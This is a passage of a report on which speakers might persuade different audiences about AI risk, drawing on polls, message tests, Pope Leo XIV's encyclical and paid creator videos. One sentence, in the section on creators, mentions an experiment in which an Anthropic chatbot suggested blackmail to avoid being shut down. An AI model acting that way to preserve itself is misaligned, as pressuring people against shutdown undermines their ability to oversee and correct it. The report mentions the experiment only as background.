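| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, which fits the earlier finding that credible speakers have the most influence on people who know little about a subject. But attendees described their familiarity only after the talk, and those whom Soares had surprised may have been more likely to say they had heard only a little before. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a pattern.

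The people who chose to attend an event about a book with that title were an unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, they already thought extinction or something like it was about as likely as not, and 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. They replied anonymously, but they could still tell which answer he would like.

Like the discussions at French science festivals, the talk had no control group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analysed his effect on the audience. The organisers could have created a control group by inviting twice as many people and randomly asking half of them to come a week later. If both halves had answered the survey twice in the first week, comparing their changes would have shown how much of the 6-point rise came from the talk.

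## Speakers for particular audiences on AI risk

The people who heard Nate Soares at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening talk on human extinction. To reach other people, campaigners increasingly rely on speakers with followings, such as conservative broadcasters, religious leaders, unions and YouTube presenters. Researchers have tested hardly any of these speakers' effects on opinion about AI. The speakers also tend to talk about different dangers, so it is hard to tell whether an audience is responding to the speaker or the subject.

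### Jobs, children and extinction

The best evidence on which subjects people find compelling comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes its test of 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, so they couldn't rate every message highly.

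Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, inequality and mental health lower, and extinction last. Extinction was worst or second-worst in most groups but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test only ranks messages against each other. It doesn't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind, or that the extinction messages didn't. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

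The messages had no named speaker, so the differences came from their content. A union official will usually talk about jobs and a parent about children, so if a union official persuades more people than a computer scientist does, the subject may be the reason. Researchers could test this by having each speaker address both subjects. They would need about 2,180 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 8,700 in total, to detect that a speaker's advantage is 0.12 standard deviations larger on one subject than on the other.

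The most popular topic may not lead to the policy a campaigner wants. Someone worried about her job may want retraining, and a parent may want age checks on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such everyday concerns to create demand for broader rules on AI, but they did not test this.

### Conservatives and liberals

Conservatives need less persuading on AI rules than their usual dislike of regulation would suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%) and testing the most capable models for national security threats (65% to 56%). In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

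These results suggest that a retired military officer talking about security might persuade conservatives. Mike Mullen, once the most senior US military officer, has called for a ban on superintelligence, but nobody has measured how conservatives respond to him. The most prominent conservative speakers on AI risk are Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Both have large followings, but conservatives were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023. Either the two men have persuaded few people, or others, such as the president, have offset their effect.

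Liberals hear about AI risk from Senator Bernie Sanders, who made a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic. Liberals' concern about extinction rose over the same period, but too many people and events could have contributed to attribute the increase to any one speaker. Liberals also trust scientists more than conservatives do, and in focus groups they found the AI executives' warnings fairly convincing. A campaign therefore has plenty of speakers whom liberals find credible, but fewer liberals still need to be convinced that there is a danger.

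### Allies from opposite sides

Some campaigns recruit from both the left and the right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. They include Bannon, Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. A later declaration of priorities for AI policy brought together Bannon, Beck, Sanders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, labour unions and a conservative think tank.

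Such alliances reach more people, since few follow both Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex. They could also add credibility, because party loyalty can't explain a position that Bannon and Rice share. But an organiser who approaches hundreds of public figures will probably find a few supporters from each side whether or not the danger is real, just as an industry can usually find a convert to speak for it.

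A signature is more informative when the signer has something to lose by signing. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, signed the superintelligence statement although officials in Trump's White House were dismissing such fears. An evangelical Republican who already follows Moore learns more from his signature than from a long list of celebrities.

An alliance could also gain less support than its members would separately. Suppose a well-known partisan raises support for a policy by four points in his own party and lowers it by three in the other. If the effects add up, two opposing partisans who sign together raise support by one point in each party, but each could have raised it by four by speaking only to his own side. An alliance does better only if signing together makes each of them more believable. Researchers could test this by showing people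 the statement with Bannon's name, Rice's name, both or neither.

The organisers released the statement with a poll in which 30% of American adults said superhuman AI should never be developed and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. The poll shows that many people agreed with the signatories, but not that the signatories had persuaded them.

### Pope Leo XIV and religious believers

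The most prominent religious speaker on AI is Pope Leo XIV, the first pope born in the United States. According to PBS News, he called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity within days of his election in 2025. On 25 May 2026 he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), in which he called for robust regulation and urged developers to put the common good before profit. He also warned of deeper inequality, weaker human relationships and concentrated power, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

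The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) includes a speech by the Pope. He said AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. His examples were autonomous weapons and algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare or work. He did not mention human extinction, and he said the Church has no technical answers to offer.

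Pope Leo is popular with US voters. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, and about 42% felt positive about him, 8% negative and 36% neutral. The other 14% didn't know him or weren't sure. His net rating of +34 points was the highest of any person or group in the poll. Voters already felt more negative than positive about AI, by 46% to 26%, almost three months before the encyclical.

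That spring he condemned the American war with Iran, and Trump attacked him for it. In an August poll reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump* (2026), 75% of Pennsylvania Democrats viewed him favourably, compared with 40% of Republicans, and 37% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. In the NBC poll, at most about 19% of Republicans felt negative about him, even assuming that every negative answer came from a Republican. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because the NBC poll offered a neutral answer, and Pennsylvania is only one state.

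Catholics of both parties still like Pope Leo. Pew Research Center (2026) found just after the encyclical that 78% of American Catholics viewed him favourably, and Religion News Service (2026) reports 84% among those who lean Democratic and 72% among those who lean Republican. But people can like a pope without taking his side. When YouGov (2026) asked in April whom Americans agreed with more about the Iran war, Republicans chose Trump and Vice President J.D. Vance over Leo by 66% to 10%. Catholics chose Leo, but only by 42% to 31%.

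No published study seems to have tested whether Leo has changed anyone's views on AI. The encyclical spread well beyond the Church, and the Associated Press (2026) describes enthusiastic posts from non-Catholics. But sharing a post doesn't mean someone has changed their mind, and many of these people may have disliked AI already.

The closest evidence concerns Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used a survey of the same Americans in March and October 2015. Support for climate action rose more among Catholics who attended church weekly than among everyone else. Those weekly churchgoers who had doubted global warming also became more certain it was happening, though that result could more easily be due to chance. Francis visited the United States in September, so the survey measured the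 effect of his visit as well as the encyclical.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* found a much smaller effect. It draws on about 1,400 interviews shortly before the letter and a similar number starting two weeks after it. People who had heard of the letter were no more concerned overall, but they were more divided. Liberals who knew of it were more worried than other liberals, and conservatives who knew of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics also rated the pope as less credible on the climate. The researchers concluded that the letter had backfired with conservatives, but it may not have caused the division. People who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear of such a letter and to hold firm views.

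The two studies can both be right if Francis persuaded only regular churchgoers, who are too few to shift a national average. That suggests Leo could influence practising Catholics on AI, though this may be harder than it was for Francis on climate change. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found that support for climate action rose more with belief in the facts of climate change than with seeing it as a religious issue. Francis could cite a scientific consensus on the climate, but researchers disagree about the gravest risks of AI.

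Leo is also a less obvious choice for Protestants, who sided with Trump and Vance over him on Iran by 44% to 39%. An evangelical such as Moore might do better with them. Believers may be open to the subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people who were more religious were more likely to support regulating or banning AI that has experiences of its own. But that is a narrow question, and the correlation doesn't show that a religious leader influenced them.

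### Workers and parents

Unions can reach workers through people the workers already know. A union official is an interested party, since she gains if members worry about their jobs. But her interests are close to theirs, so they should be less suspicious of her than of a company. No poll or experiment seems to show whether members believe their unions about AI.

The case for using union speakers therefore rests mainly on their subject, jobs. Jobs did well in the message test, and 57% of the roughly 10,000 people Seismic surveyed in five countries worried about AI's effect on employment. In Seismic's focus groups, however, people seldom thought of losing a job to AI as a political problem and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Union officials may be well placed to change this because they can propose collective action, but this has not been tested.

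Parents hear about AI risk from other parents. In September 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, who had each lost a teenage son to suicide after he confided in a chatbot, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Both had sued the companies involved, so some listeners might discount their testimony, but most would probably see grief as their stronger motive.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of such deaths spread in late August 2025. The timing suggests that the stories drew attention to regulation as well as to the families, though searches don't show what people think about it. In the earlier five-country survey, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Messages about children also did well among people without children, and they performed the most consistently of all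 the themes, so a parent may be a good speaker for other audiences too. People may not believe her about superintelligence, however, because losing a child gives her no special knowledge of it.

### Daily users and paid creators

People who use AI every day trust AI executives more than other people do, but many also follow creators who make videos about technology. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group called "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI heavily, worry about its risks and often join protests. The researchers sorted people into 20 groups and highlighted five partly because those groups were worried and politically active, so this group's worry and activism partly reflect how it was selected.

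Safety organisations now pay creators to reach particular audiences. ControlAI, a British non-profit, has its own YouTube channel, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos there received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects, and the Frame Fellowship supported creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content was about AI's effects on society.

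These figures measure reach, and nobody has published a comparison of viewers' opinions with those of similar people who didn't watch. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who learned this might still accept the programme's evidence, but would have little reason to see the sponsored episode as his personal warning.

Competition for views can also damage a creator's credibility. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research, after which it received 10 million views. A viewer who finds the title misleading may trust his next video less.

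Late disclosure of funding is a bigger risk. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI gravely endangers humanity. He believes that an unpaid creator would warn about the danger 50% of the time if it is real and 10% if it is not, and that a paid creator would warn about it 60% of the time if it is real and 40% if it is not.

| What the viewer knows when he hears a warning | Belief in the danger afterwards |
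|---|---|
| Nobody paid the creator | 56% |
| A campaign paid the creator | 27% |
| The creator once hid a payment, so this warning has an even chance of being paid for | 35% |

If he learns of the payment late, his belief should fall from 56% to 27%. The last row shows the lasting damage. Even a sincere, unpaid warning from the same creator would now raise his belief by only 15 points instead of 36. Real viewers may not revise their opinions this precisely. Because of the sleeper effect, late disclosure might harm the creator more than it harms the argument.

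Most news items that cited Patrick Moore on nuclear power left out his industry funding, which suggests that many viewers would never learn that a creator had been paid. That could tempt a campaign to hide its payments, but a single exposure could make people doubt every creator who warns about AI, including unpaid ones.

### Campaigns funded by industry

The same questions apply to speakers on the other side: who pays them, whether they would say the same without the money, and when the audience learns about the funding. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump back super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, these groups call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but some names may not become public until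 after the vote.

AI companies would gain from lighter rules, so listeners have good reason to discount their reassurances. But the funders of safety campaigns have interests too. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most important donors, were early investors in Anthropic. A sceptic could suspect that they want rules that suit the company, even though some of the groups in the movement want to stop work that Anthropic is doing.

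There seems to be no public test of whether the super PACs' advertisements change views on AI. The campaign over GM food labels in California suggests that the advertisements would work best if they pointed out specific flaws in a proposed law, though this is an inference from a 2012 vote on a different product.

### Legislators

Leo has directly called on Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI, OSV News reports. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, cites Catholic policy experts who think the encyclical is shaping discussions in Congress, and McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, describes a congressman's support for it. But Catholic experts have a reason to think the pope is influential, and a politician may endorse an encyclical because it supports what he already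 wanted. *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (Beecher Local, 2026) reports a mixed reaction in Trump's cabinet and counts Vance among the many Americans who share some of the pope's unease about AI.

Legislators also listen to voters and donors. The AI Policy Institute's survey gives them some reason to act, since 65% of likely voters preferred a required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred a voluntary one. But people in Seismic's survey ranked AI below war, unemployment and other problems, and a legislator can safely ignore a popular measure if few people will base their vote on it.

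Experts can sometimes influence officials without first winning over the public, as John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin seem to have done with their warning about radiation from reactors. By inference, an AI engineer who can point to a specific fault and a rule that would fix it may influence a legislator more than a famous person with a general warning would.

The table gives a plausible speaker for each audience. None of the pairings has direct experimental support on AI.

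| Audience | Plausible speaker | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | A retired military officer, on security | Trump voters responded more than most to messages about weapons of mass destruction | The messages had no named speaker |
| Liberals | An independent scientist | High trust in scientists | Many liberals are already worried |
| Religious believers | Pope Leo for practising Catholics, an evangelical leader for evangelicals | Weekly churchgoers became more supportive of climate action after the 2015 encyclical | Another study found no overall effect, and neither was about AI |
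| Workers and union members | An official from their own union, on jobs | Jobs ranked first of six themes | No evidence that members believe their unions about AI |
| Parents | A parent whose child was harmed, on chatbots | Messages about children did consistently well | Her credibility may not extend to catastrophic risks |
| Daily AI users | A creator they already watch, with any payment disclosed at the start | Sponsored videos received over a million views each | Views don't measure persuasion |
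| Legislators | An engineer with a specific fault to report | Inference from nuclear power: regulators proposed tighter radiation limits after two scientists' warning | One case, involving a regulator rather than a legislature |
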